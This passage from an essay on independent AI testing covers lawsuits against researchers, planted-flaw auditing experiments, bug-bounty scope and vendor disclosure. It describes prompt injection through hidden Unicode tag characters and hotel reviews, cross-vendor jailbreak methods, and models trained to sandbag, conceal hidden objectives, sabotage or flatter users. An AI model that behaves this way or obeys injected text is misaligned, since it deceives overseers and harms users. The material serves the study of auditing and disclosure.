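X appealed, arguing that its claims concerned "data security", not speech, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on September 30, 2026, and has not yet ruled. The judges seemed skeptical of X's arguments. One questioned the company's theory of contract damages, and another doubted that nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

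If CCDH wins the appeal, companies in the western states will find it harder to use contract claims to recover money they lost because of accurate criticism. That would help an AI evaluator who publishes embarrassing results, but it wouldn't stop a company from closing the evaluator's account. Although CCDH won in the first court, it has spent more than three years defending itself, and many small research groups could not afford such a long defense.

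Two months after X sued, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers at Reuters' request. Of these, 104 (62%) said they were concerned about possible legal action over their data or findings (Dang, 2023, *Elon Musk's X restructuring curtails disinformation research, spurs legal fears*). Respondents also listed 30 canceled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform.

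The survey comes unusually close to a count of missing tests, but most of them probably had little to do with the lawsuit. A majority of respondents said they had canceled or paused their studies because of changes to X's API, which no longer had free academic access and now cost between $100 and $42,000 a month. One researcher, who was studying how people on X discuss rape, moved to another platform because of both legal risk and doubts about data collected without the API. Nobody had asked the same people about their legal fears before the lawsuit, so the survey can't show how much the lawsuit increased those fears.

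### Do these cases add up to a chilling effect?

Researchers' reports show that fear of legal action has stopped some research on computer systems, but it is much harder to tell how much AI testing this fear has stopped.

The available samples could exaggerate the problem. People with a frightening story are more likely to answer a call for interviews about legal risk. Journalists write about the artist a company banned rather than the thousands of users who jailbroke a chatbot without consequences. Advocates for researchers collect bad cases and have reason to publicize them.

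The same samples could also understate the problem. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their discussions included only people who chose to do safety research and left out those deterred by legal uncertainty. A student who picked a safer topic five years ago may not think of that choice as a legal experience. Researchers who settle a dispute quietly may be unable to discuss it. Even lawyers who had helped hundreds of researchers told Park and Thomas they lacked a complete picture. These biases may not cancel out, and nobody knows which is larger.

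Lawsuits against good-faith AI testers seem to be rare. When Longpre and colleagues argued for legal protection in March 2024, their example from generative AI was OpenAI's accusation against the Times. They would surely have preferred to cite a lawsuit against a safety researcher if they had known of one. This suggests that companies did not normally sue testers during the first years of public chatbots, though it doesn't rule out later cases.

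Supporters of legal protection reply that a threat can deter researchers even without a lawsuit, and Doe and Whittaker's survey supports this. Pisaniello and colleagues also heard that threats are disruptive and expensive even when the legal basis is doubtful and the company never follows through. AI companies have less need to sue than most, since they can close a researcher's account.

The models researchers choose to test also provide mixed evidence of deterrence. Longpre and colleagues found that most red teaming concentrated on Meta's Llama 2 and on OpenAI's models. Llama was popular partly because nobody could suspend researchers who ran it themselves. That looks like an effort to avoid suspension, but Llama also gave them deeper access. And OpenAI's models would probably not have been among the most heavily tested if its terms had very strongly deterred researchers.

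Xiao and colleagues also report that academics in security, platform auditing and attacks on machine learning have "found ways to continue their research" despite considerable barriers. They note that academics tend to give more weight to ethics than to law when assessing a study's risks. Such academics may run a test they consider right even if a contract forbids it. But researchers can stay in a field while avoiding its riskiest questions, and the versions of studies they dropped do not appear in a list of published papers.

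Lack of money may limit researchers more than legal risk does. According to CAAD, a coalition that campaigns against climate disinformation, *The State of Independent Technology Research 2025* drew on nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries and found that 85% named a lack of resources as their biggest challenge and 60% struggled to get the information they needed. The two problems overlap, because a well-funded group can hire a lawyer and replace a closed account. But a researcher who can't afford thousands of model queries can't run a test that requires them, even if every company promises not to sue.

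Legal risk probably does deter AI testing, but unevenly. The effect should be weakest for ordinary jailbreaks, which people routinely publish with few known consequences, and strongest for work that embarrasses a company or depends on an account the researcher can't replace. It is likely to deter graduate students and independent researchers more than security firms with their own lawyers. A useful next step would be to survey AI testers about which planned studies they dropped, and whether the reason was law, access or money.

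## Experiments that vary how much testers may see

An experiment can show whether testers miss a flaw, which researchers' accounts of their own work can't do for flaws that everybody missed. The organizers plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. By giving some testers more access than others, the organizers can also measure how much a limit on access hinders them.

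With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the tester inspect the model's weights, read its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and train it further. Most outside evaluations have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

### One hidden objective, four teams

Many later experiments follow the pattern of a game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the systems that grade models during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of them found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training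 data, while the fourth could only query the model.

This result is weak evidence that access matters. Even if access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with ordinary access. The successful teams had both weights and training data, so the result can't show which of the two helped.

Anthropic later replayed the game with AI agents, which can repeat it many times without remembering the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding the objective. But Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

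### Detecting deliberate underperformance

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a harder game with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models. Two were "sandbagging", or scoring worse on tests than they could. The other three were honest, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to cause false alarms.

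A blue team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging. For the first 160 person-hours, it could query the models, read transcripts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's activations. For the next 80 hours, it could also train the models. The table gives the team's probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Before training access | After training access |
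|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After 160 hours it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Training then showed that Cedar was sandbagging, because a single correct example restored its full performance. The team also mistakenly became less suspicious of Oak. The team was short of time as well as access, and had no chance to train Oak on the one test where it was sandbagging. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have revealed the sandbagging.

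This was an imperfect comparison of outsiders with insiders. The blue team already had probes in the first phase but didn't trust them enough to rely on them. By the second phase, it had spent 160 hours with the same models. The rules also favored white-box methods, since the red team could train its models to defeat black-box but not white-box detection. Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate how often any method works.

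### When AI agents do the auditing

Sheshadri and colleagues ran many more investigations by using AI agents as auditors. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret preference for one country's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behavior.

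With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best set of tools reached 58.0% without access to the model's internals, relying on a second AI model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue. All the white-box tools, which do use the internals, did worse than that, and one meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar ranking with models trained to keep a secret. White-box methods helped, but black-box methods did best in every setting.

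These findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's replay of the hidden-objective game, in which reading the model's internals was important. The way the flaw was planted may explain the difference. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped on some models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, a method inspired by the original game. The success rate on those models rose from 40.2% with chat to an average of 46.9% with white-box tools. On models with stronger training against confessing, white-box tools were on average slightly worse than chat.

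"Black-box" access in these experiments is also broader than what most outsiders get. The best tool in AuditBench needs a model that will continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which consumer chatbots don't offer. Even in the 35.5% baseline, the agent could write the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that an application vendor normally controls. Someone testing a vendor's finished chatbot would have less access and might find less.

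The agents could also be poor at using white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues saw them ignore useful tools, chase false leads and misread good evidence. But in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no benefit even with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. They asked agents to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change a behavior that nobody had planted, such as an unexpected coding mistake. Agents with one of three tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. Most of the behaviors were fairly simple, so the tools might still help with subtler ones.

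The most direct comparison of black-box and white-box access used networks with at most 38,401 weights, whereas language models have billions. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra audit networks that predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, and it did as well with only the network's predictions as with its weights.

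Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted 24 flaws in models trained on data from real stroke patients. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs using only queries. It also reported many other problems, and of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. A systematic search is practical for these models because they take only 25 inputs, whereas a chatbot accepts any text.

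Black-box methods can also work on a large model if its flaw isn't well hidden. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but didn't train them to conceal it. A human auditor with about 2,100 automatically generated transcripts picked out all three within two hours and cleared two benign models. But this auditor was the Anthropic researcher who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, and the transcripts could include the model's private reasoning, which few outsiders get to see. The automated auditor alone flagged only one of the three.

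Rarer flaws are much harder to find with black-box techniques. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested models given a hidden loyalty that showed only in special circumstances. Auditors using standard black-box techniques found nothing until they knew whom the model favored, and even then they succeeded at most 17% of the time.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box audits also did better on models that were more likely to output a description of their planted bias (correlation 0.79). Auditors may therefore have a high success rate only because the organizers planted a flaw that was easy to find.

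### The argument for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that auditors need to do more than query a model. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. They can prove that a failure exists by triggering it, but they can't rule one out with a finite number of queries. A tester who sees only the final answer also can't study a product's filters separately from its model.

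They argued that white-box access makes automated attacks stronger and lets auditors look for knowledge that a model doesn't reveal. Further training can bring out dangerous abilities that safety training has only suppressed. They also called for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and internal test results. To limit leaks, they suggested letting auditors run analyses remotely without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms at the developer's offices.

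The paper reviewed earlier research and did not run a new experiment. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) made the milder claim that an audit needs at least black-box access. It added that queries show how a system would behave in practice and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. Policy writers still rely on the stronger claim. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites Casper's group in describing black-box methods as unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger switches on.

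The newer experiments support some parts of the 2024 argument much better than others. Further training was the most effective way to detect sandbagging in the game Taylor's group ran, although it sometimes raised honest models' scores too. Access to training data helped Anthropic's agents, and in Lamerton and Roger's study an AI monitor that read samples of the data could pick out planted examples. The case for reading activations looks weaker, because tools that do this have often added little or nothing to a good set of queries.

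An auditor who finds the one planted flaw has still not shown that the model has no others. The experiments also put their flaws inside models, so they don't test whether separate access to filters would help. On this evidence, developers would probably help evaluators more by letting them train the model and search its training data than by letting them read its activations.

### An invited bounty and an open challenge

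Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) describes two tests that differed in who could take part. Both targeted classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, and both offered a prize for a universal jailbreak.

| | Invited bounty | Open challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
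| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Forbidden questions | Ten | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One |

In the open challenge, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

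The invited testers and the public attacked different systems, so the results don't show that opening the test to the public found a flaw the invited testers had missed. The invited testers' bounty used a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then revised the system to refuse fewer of them, which may have made it easier to beat. The questions and prizes also differed, and the open challenge had an automated grader that gave participants quick feedback. Anthropic said this feedback made success easier than in a real attack.

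Chance could also account for the difference. If both systems were equally hard to break and the true rate was one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, testers who worked for 3,000 hours would find none about 44% of the time (e^(−3,000/3,700)). Still, the open challenge shows that a system can survive five days of public attack and fail on the sixth or seventh, which is a reason to be careful with any short test that finds nothing.

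### An experiment on scope alone

None of these studies varied legal risk. The organizers wanted the attacks, so the testers had little reason to fear a lawsuit, and an AI agent has no career to protect. The experiments can therefore help explain why a tester with too little access misses a flaw, but not how often fear prevents a test. The evidence from human auditors comes from only four teams in the hidden-objective game, one in the sandbagging game and a single auditor at Anthropic.

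None of them varied scope on its own either, though this would be feasible. Liu and Yang's second study is a good pattern to follow, because they fixed the planted flaws and the judging rules before the first audit. Organizers could build a test copy of a customer service assistant and plant twelve flaws in it: four in the application, four in the model's behavior, and four that appear only when the two work together. They would then randomly assign 120 experienced testers to three sets of rules.

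| Group | May test | Earns a bonus for |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Everything | Any flaw |
| Partly paid | Everything | Application flaws only |
| Restricted | The application only | Application flaws only |

Every tester would get the same copy, tools, hourly fee and written protection from legal action, and would have ten hours to work. The total bonus on offer would have to be equal across the groups, so that nobody had more money at stake. Judges who didn't know which group a tester was in would match the reports to the planted flaws. Comparing the open and partly paid groups would measure the effect of not paying for a kind of flaw, and comparing the partly paid and restricted groups would measure the effect of forbidding the test. Afterwards, the organizers could privately ask all the testers what they had noticed but not reported.

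With forty testers per group, a study would have roughly the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 20% in the share who find a particular flaw. It would take 1,200 hours of testing, less than half the effort that went into either of Anthropic's classifier tests.

The restricted group might well find more application flaws, because it would spend all its time on them. That would give vendors a reasonable argument for a narrow scope, and they could compare the extra application flaws found with the number of model flaws the group missed.

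## Flaws that start with an upstream model provider

In the planted-flaw experiments, each model had one owner, who wanted to know about the flaw. Thousands of commercial products can run on the same model, so a single flaw can appear in all of them. The upstream model provider could often fix it once for all of them. But researchers usually find the flaw in one of these products, and each company involved may have a rule that treats it as another company's responsibility.

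### How one flaw reaches many products

How a product inherits a flaw depends on where its model runs. If the application vendor sends requests to the provider's servers, the flaw and any fix the provider makes affect the product immediately. If the vendor downloads a copy of the model, the flaw stays until the vendor replaces that copy.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced the use of 16,977 models on Hugging Face, the dominant site for sharing AI models. A security database had flagged these models for problems such as files that can run hidden code when loaded. Public software projects referred to 3,757 of them (22%), in more than 5,000 code repositories. Developers had also fine-tuned flagged models into 419 new ones and used them in over 1,200 apps running on Hugging Face. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of a text, had 655,000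 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories. In the recurring code patterns they extracted, the researchers found no sign that developers checked where a model came from or tried to clean it.

A reference in code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model, and these defects are in files rather than in model behavior. A similar count for hosted models such as Claude or Gemini would be much harder, because most vendors don't publish the code that calls them.

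### How both companies can decline a report

Some application vendors refuse reports about models they didn't build. The browser maker Brave told researchers that "issues with models" are not valid vulnerabilities, according to Piao and colleagues. In late 2024, Microsoft typically paid nothing for Copilot flaws "based on third parties", such as flaws in other companies' software, or for flaws in "user-created content or applications". These exclusions covered flaws from both Microsoft's suppliers and the developers it sells to.

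Model providers tend to limit their programs to their own products. OpenAI describes its public safety bounty as covering risks "across our products". It accepts reports of hijackings of ChatGPT's agent, but the announcement doesn't mention agents that other companies build on OpenAI's models. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI accepts reports of flaws in connectors and MCP integrations that can cause material harm. But it expects researchers to follow the terms of other companies whose services are involved in these tests, so a researcher may need a calendar company's permission to look for a flaw that OpenAI would pay for.

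Each of these exclusions is reasonable on its own, but when a vendor and its provider both have one, together they can leave out of scope the flaws that arise only when the product and the model interact.

### An invented example: the travel assistant

Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on another company's model. The assistant can search hotels, read guest reviews, and change or cancel a customer's reservations. It has 100 flaws. (The company and all the numbers are invented.)

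| Where the flaw lies | Flaws | Travel company's program | Model provider's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 30 | Accepts | Declines, because the code isn't the provider's |
| Model | 40 | Declines, because the model is a third party's | Accepts |
| Interaction of the two | 30 | Declines, because the model's behavior caused it | Declines, because it depends on a customer's prompts, data or tools |

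An application flaw might let a customer see someone else's itinerary by changing a number in the web address. A model flaw might be a jailbreak that works wherever people use the model. An interaction flaw might appear when a hotel owner posts a review containing an instruction to cancel reservations at competing hotels. When a customer asks the assistant to summarize reviews, it follows the instruction and cancels the customer's booking.

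The travel company's engineers investigate and find that the booking tool worked correctly, because it received a valid request from a logged-in customer. The provider's staff paste the review into an ordinary chat, where the model may write something odd but has no reservation to cancel. Each company has checked its own part honestly and found nothing to repair.

The table favors both companies because it assumes that the provider accepts every model flaw, including jailbreaks and false answers, which few providers do. Even under that assumption, the two programs together accept only 70 of the 100 flaws. Higher rewards would not help with the other 30, because neither company has put them in scope.

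### Hidden text that Claude and Gemini obeyed

A real flaw of this kind involves Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Unicode includes "tag" characters that screens normally don't display. Its designers meant them to label the language of a text, according to AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*. An attacker can use them to write instructions that a person can't see but some models read and follow.

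The security research blog Embrace The Red documented what happened when its author reported this behavior to several companies. The table combines three of its posts about AI coding agents: *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* and *Amp Code*.

| Company and product | When the researcher reported it | Result by August 2025 |
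|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini models | February 22, 2024 | Accepted as a valid bug, but not fixed in the model |
| Anthropic, Claude models | No date given | Declined |
| OpenAI, its models | No date given | Fixed in the model or API |
| Google, Jules | May 26, 2025 | No fix that the researcher could see |
| Sourcegraph, Amp | June 14, 2025 | Fixed quickly |
| Amazon, Amazon Q | July 5, 2025 | Fixed by August 8 |

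Anthropic had replied that "we were unable to identify any security impact", according to a news report reposted by CISO2CISO. Amazon Q ran on Claude, so Amazon had to protect its own product. The researcher first wrote to an address on the project's GitHub page. Amazon then sent him to its HackerOne program, which did not cover its AI products, and adding them took a few more days. The whole process took 34 days. Amazon told him it would not issue a public advisory or a CVE number, so other vendors that used Claude had no official notice to learn from.

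Google's position seems to have hardened since it accepted the original report. Almost 19 months later, in September 2025, the security company FireTail reported hidden-text attacks on the Gemini assistant. Google declined to act and classified the problem as social engineering, according to BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII smuggling prompt injection vulnerability*.

Anthropic's answer makes some sense for a plain chatbot, where users mostly paste in the text and the model can only write back. But Amazon Q read files that strangers might have written and could run commands on a programmer's computer. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) later found that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed hidden instructions much more often when they could run code, although the highest rates occurred only when the prompt explained how to decode the text. The security impact therefore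 depends largely on what the customer connects to the model, and a provider that tests only the model can easily miss it.

A fix in the model has drawbacks too. Graves warns that removing all invisible characters would damage some Indic scripts and emoji. But OpenAI showed that a provider can filter the tag characters, and its filter protected vendors that didn't know about the attack. The timeline comes almost entirely from one researcher, who said he was describing the providers' positions as far as he knew, and any of them may have changed since.

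### A disputed design in Anthropic's connection software

A dispute in April 2026 followed the same pattern but concerned software rather than a model. Anthropic publishes development kits for MCP, the standard that connects models to tools. A product built with these kits can start a tool on the same computer by running a command from a configuration file. If an outsider can change that file, through a carelessly built web form or a malicious plugin, they can run their own commands.

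OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes this as a flaw in the kits, which every developer who uses them inherits. The company repeatedly asked Anthropic to restrict which commands the kits would run. Anthropic declined, called the behavior "expected" and left developers to check the input. OX Security then made more than 30 disclosures to affected projects. Of the ten products in its published list, three had a patch, six were marked only "reported" and one had a warning. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* counted one of those three, DocsGPT, as still unpatched.

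A software developer defended Anthropic in the comments under the Tom's Hardware article. He argued that the kits exist to run commands, that an attacker who supplies a malicious plugin could move the harmful code from the command into the plugin itself, and that the companies that run plugin marketplaces should keep such plugins out. This is a good answer for malicious plugins, but a weaker one for products whose web forms let strangers edit the configuration. A safer default might have stopped some attacks on those products, though perhaps not all, since one of the ten listed flaws is a way around a product's own list of allowed commands. OX Security sells tools that detect this problem, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasize the danger.

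Anthropic and OX Security disagreed about who was responsible. Whichever was right, each downstream project meanwhile had to find out about the problem and write its own fix. Anthropic had also donated MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025 but continued to maintain the kits, so anyone who wants the standard itself changed may now have to persuade two organizations.

### Flaws that several providers share

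A transferable flaw affects several providers' models at once. It is the hardest kind of flaw to report because no single company can fix it, even if every company accepts responsibility for its own products.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) documents two such flaws. The center, based at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers report flaws that involve more than one company. One jailbreak placed a fictional scenario inside another. The other began by asking the model how it should not answer a request. Both worked with almost the same wording on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's model, and the nested fiction also worked on Meta's.

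The center notified five companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published on April 25. The first five had 50 days to respond, and X had 17. The center lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but records no notice to Microsoft, perhaps because Copilot relied on OpenAI's models.

The center recorded a statement from only one of the seven companies, DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", but said it would keep improving its protections. But the center says in its summary that various vendors provided statements and changed their services, so others may have replied or made fixes that aren't in the vendor records. The public can't tell which services are still vulnerable.

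The center rated each jailbreak as low in severity on its own but was more concerned that the jailbreaks worked on so many systems. A company that judges bounty reports only by their effect on its own product can't account for this. Eight companies could each reasonably decide that the flaw is minor, even though it gives an attacker a method that works almost everywhere.

Without a coordinator, the researcher alone has to report a flaw to every developer it involves. Companies that receive reports of AI flaws don't share them with other groups by default, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). When researchers asked Longpre, Zhu and colleagues where to report flaws that involved several developers, the answer was often to fill in several different forms.

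Disclosure quickly becomes more work when the affected products are small. For *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of AI apps on model-sharing sites, researchers sent 643 disclosure emails. They also reported 27 backdoored apps to the hosting platforms, which had removed eight by the time of writing. But they didn't tell app owners about flaws in the platforms themselves, because the platforms hadn't fixed them yet. Withholding this information was responsible, since publicizing an unfixed flaw can help attackers, but it also meant the owners couldn't take precautions.

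### The case for leaving suppliers out of scope

An application vendor has good reasons to exclude its supplier's model from its bug bounty. It can't authorize attacks on systems it doesn't own, and it can't retrain the model, so it would be paying for reports that its engineers could only pass on. Researchers could also send one jailbreak to hundreds of vendors that use the same model and ask each of them for a reward.

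Providers have a similar problem with flaws in their customers' products. They may not know what instructions the customer gave the model, what data the model read or what its tools can do. Without that information, they may be unable to reproduce a flaw or tell whether changing the model would fix it.

The argument about authorization is sound, but it is only about permission to test. A vendor can still read a report from someone who noticed a problem during normal use or from a researcher who has the provider's permission.

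The argument about repair is weaker, because a vendor that can't repair a model can usually limit the damage in its own product, and that is often enough to deal with an interaction flaw. Amazon and Sourcegraph both protected their products from hidden text without changing the underlying model. Sourcegraph apparently just removed the invisible characters before the text reached the model. The travel company in the invented example could require customers to confirm every cancellation, or keep the assistant from canceling anything while it reads reviews.

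### Forwarding reports and naming the model

Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either run a disclosure program and forward relevant reports to the model provider, or name the AI services they use and direct researchers to the right policy. Many vendors are not ready to forward reports, since only 17% of those in the study that were not model providers had a disclosure program covering AI.

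Forwarding helps when the provider doesn't know about a flaw. It would have made little difference to the hidden-text problem, since the major providers already knew and most had chosen not to fix it. A forwarding duty would be more useful if the provider also had to say whether it would fix the flaw or expected its customers to. Other vendors could then protect themselves without waiting for a researcher to test their products one by one. A provider might also take a request from a large customer like Amazon more seriously than one from a stranger.

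A forwarded report needs enough detail to be useful. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it (through a website, an API or another company's product) and the location, which affects the applicable law. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text field. Outside researchers often lack these details, which the vendor can usually supply.

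Naming the model takes a vendor less work than forwarding reports to its provider. The researcher who broke Amp could only guess that it used Claude or Gemini, so he could not have known where else to send his report. Disclosure helps attackers somewhat, because different providers' models are vulnerable to different kinds of hidden text. But attackers can often work out the provider by experimenting, so secrecy probably hinders honest researchers more than it hinders criminals. A published name can also go out of date when a vendor changes models or, like GitHub, lets customers choose. Vendors would solve this by including the model and version in each conversation's technical details.

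Neither measure determines who should fix an interaction flaw. Even if the travel company names its provider and sends it every model-related report, the provider will decline the same 30 flaws as before. The travel company has to accept them as flaws in its own product and ask the provider for help when necessary.

### Sharing one report with everyone affected

Longpre and Zhu's group built a reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A researcher can fill in one form and choose to send the report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) supports a similar idea, a coordination center where companies subscribe to labels. Meta, for example, could subscribe to "Llama 3.3" and receive reports about any product that runs on that model.

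Such a system would save researchers a great deal of work on transferable flaws and make it harder for a company to say that nobody had told it. But it couldn't make companies respond. The two jailbreaks of 2025 already had a coordinator, which contacted seven companies and recorded one statement. Sending an unfixed jailbreak to many recipients also increases the chance of a leak, so a shared system needs rules about who receives the full prompt and who receives only a warning.

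A coordinator could be most valuable for interaction flaws because it can bring both companies together, which few individual researchers have the standing to do. The travel company could share its prompts and tool settings, the provider could test the model with them, and the two could agree on a fix.

### Paying for the effect, whoever owns the code

In December 2025, Microsoft announced a policy that avoids much of the argument about ownership. In *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), it promised that any critical vulnerability with "a direct and demonstrable impact" on its online services would be eligible for a bounty, whether the code was Microsoft's, a third party's or open source. Microsoft also said it would do whatever was needed to fix the problem. It observed that vulnerabilities often appear where components interact, as with the 30 flaws that both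 programs miss in the invented example.

The announcement mentions commercial software and open-source components but not AI models. If another company's model in a Microsoft service let an attacker read customers' files, a researcher could make a strong case that the flaw qualifies, because eligibility depends on a flaw's effect. Microsoft could still argue that a model's behavior isn't a vulnerability in code. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text probably wouldn't qualify, and the word "critical" also excludes many less serious flaws.

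By August 2026, Microsoft had awarded more than $800,000 for over 300 additional reports under the policy, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. That is about 4% of the more than $20 million it paid in bounties over the year, so the wider scope did not overwhelm the program's budget. The policy's totals also include flaws in Microsoft's own previously unlisted services, and they don't show how many reports involved a supplier's product or an AI model.

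0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program, uses a similar test for AI products. It pays for prompt injections that make an application read, change or run something without permission. The program covers seven products, each from a different company, including Cursor and Microsoft's Copilot. Flaws that affect only the model's output go to a separate track. A researcher can therefore sell an interaction flaw in one of those products without first proving which company caused it. But Mozilla can't repair the product, and the seven products are only a tiny part of the market.

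The travel company could adopt the same approach by accepting any flaw that lets an outsider read, change or cancel a customer's booking, whichever component is at fault. If 12 of the 30 interaction flaws do that, the program would then accept those 12. The other 18, such as bad visa advice caused by a confusing combination of instructions and data, would need a broader rule about harm to customers.

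Small vendors would find Microsoft's promise harder to keep, because they have less influence over their suppliers. They would also need the model provider's consent before inviting anyone to attack the model through their product. Providers could give that consent in advance, much as Amazon does for its cloud customers. A provider could limit its consent to vendors with a disclosure program and require testers to use labeled accounts, so it could tell them apart from attackers.

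## What tests miss when live systems are off limits

Even when every company involved consents, a researcher usually has to leave other people's accounts and data alone, and may have to work on a test copy. The copy can run the same model as the live system and still lack some of its flaws, because those flaws depend on who uses the product, their history with it or how many users it has.

### What a test copy leaves out

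| Only in the live system | A flaw that a test copy could hide |
|---|---|
| Real users and their data | A storage error lets the assistant quote one customer's messages to another |
| Memory of past conversations | The chatbot agrees with a user more readily as it stores more about them |
| Tools with real effects | A payment seems to fail, the agent tries again, and the bank charges the customer twice |
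| Routing, which sends each request to one of several models | At busy times, dangerous questions go to a smaller model that refuses fewer of them |
| Unannounced updates | A safeguard that passed a test in May stops working in June |
| Long conversations | The chatbot gives sound medical advice at first and drops it after hours of argument |
| Scale | A failure that occurs once in a million conversations never comes up |

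These flaws are examples, and a good test copy would catch some of them. Its builders can invent a memory for the model or let a conversation run for days. Scale is much harder to reproduce. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 test conversations. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had just one conversation a week, the same failure would occur about 500 times a week.

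### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

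OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model update, one that tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. Results generally looked good in offline tests, which use prepared material before release, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of real users tried the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update. None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while.

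OpenAI's early assessment was that the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one.

The sycophancy case is limited evidence for live testing, because the live A/B test also missed the flaw. OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the model. Testing a copy of the model with the right questions might have caught the problem, and OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

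Still, two features of the live system probably made the sycophancy harder to see in advance. OpenAI admitted that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a post on its community forum). The company also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

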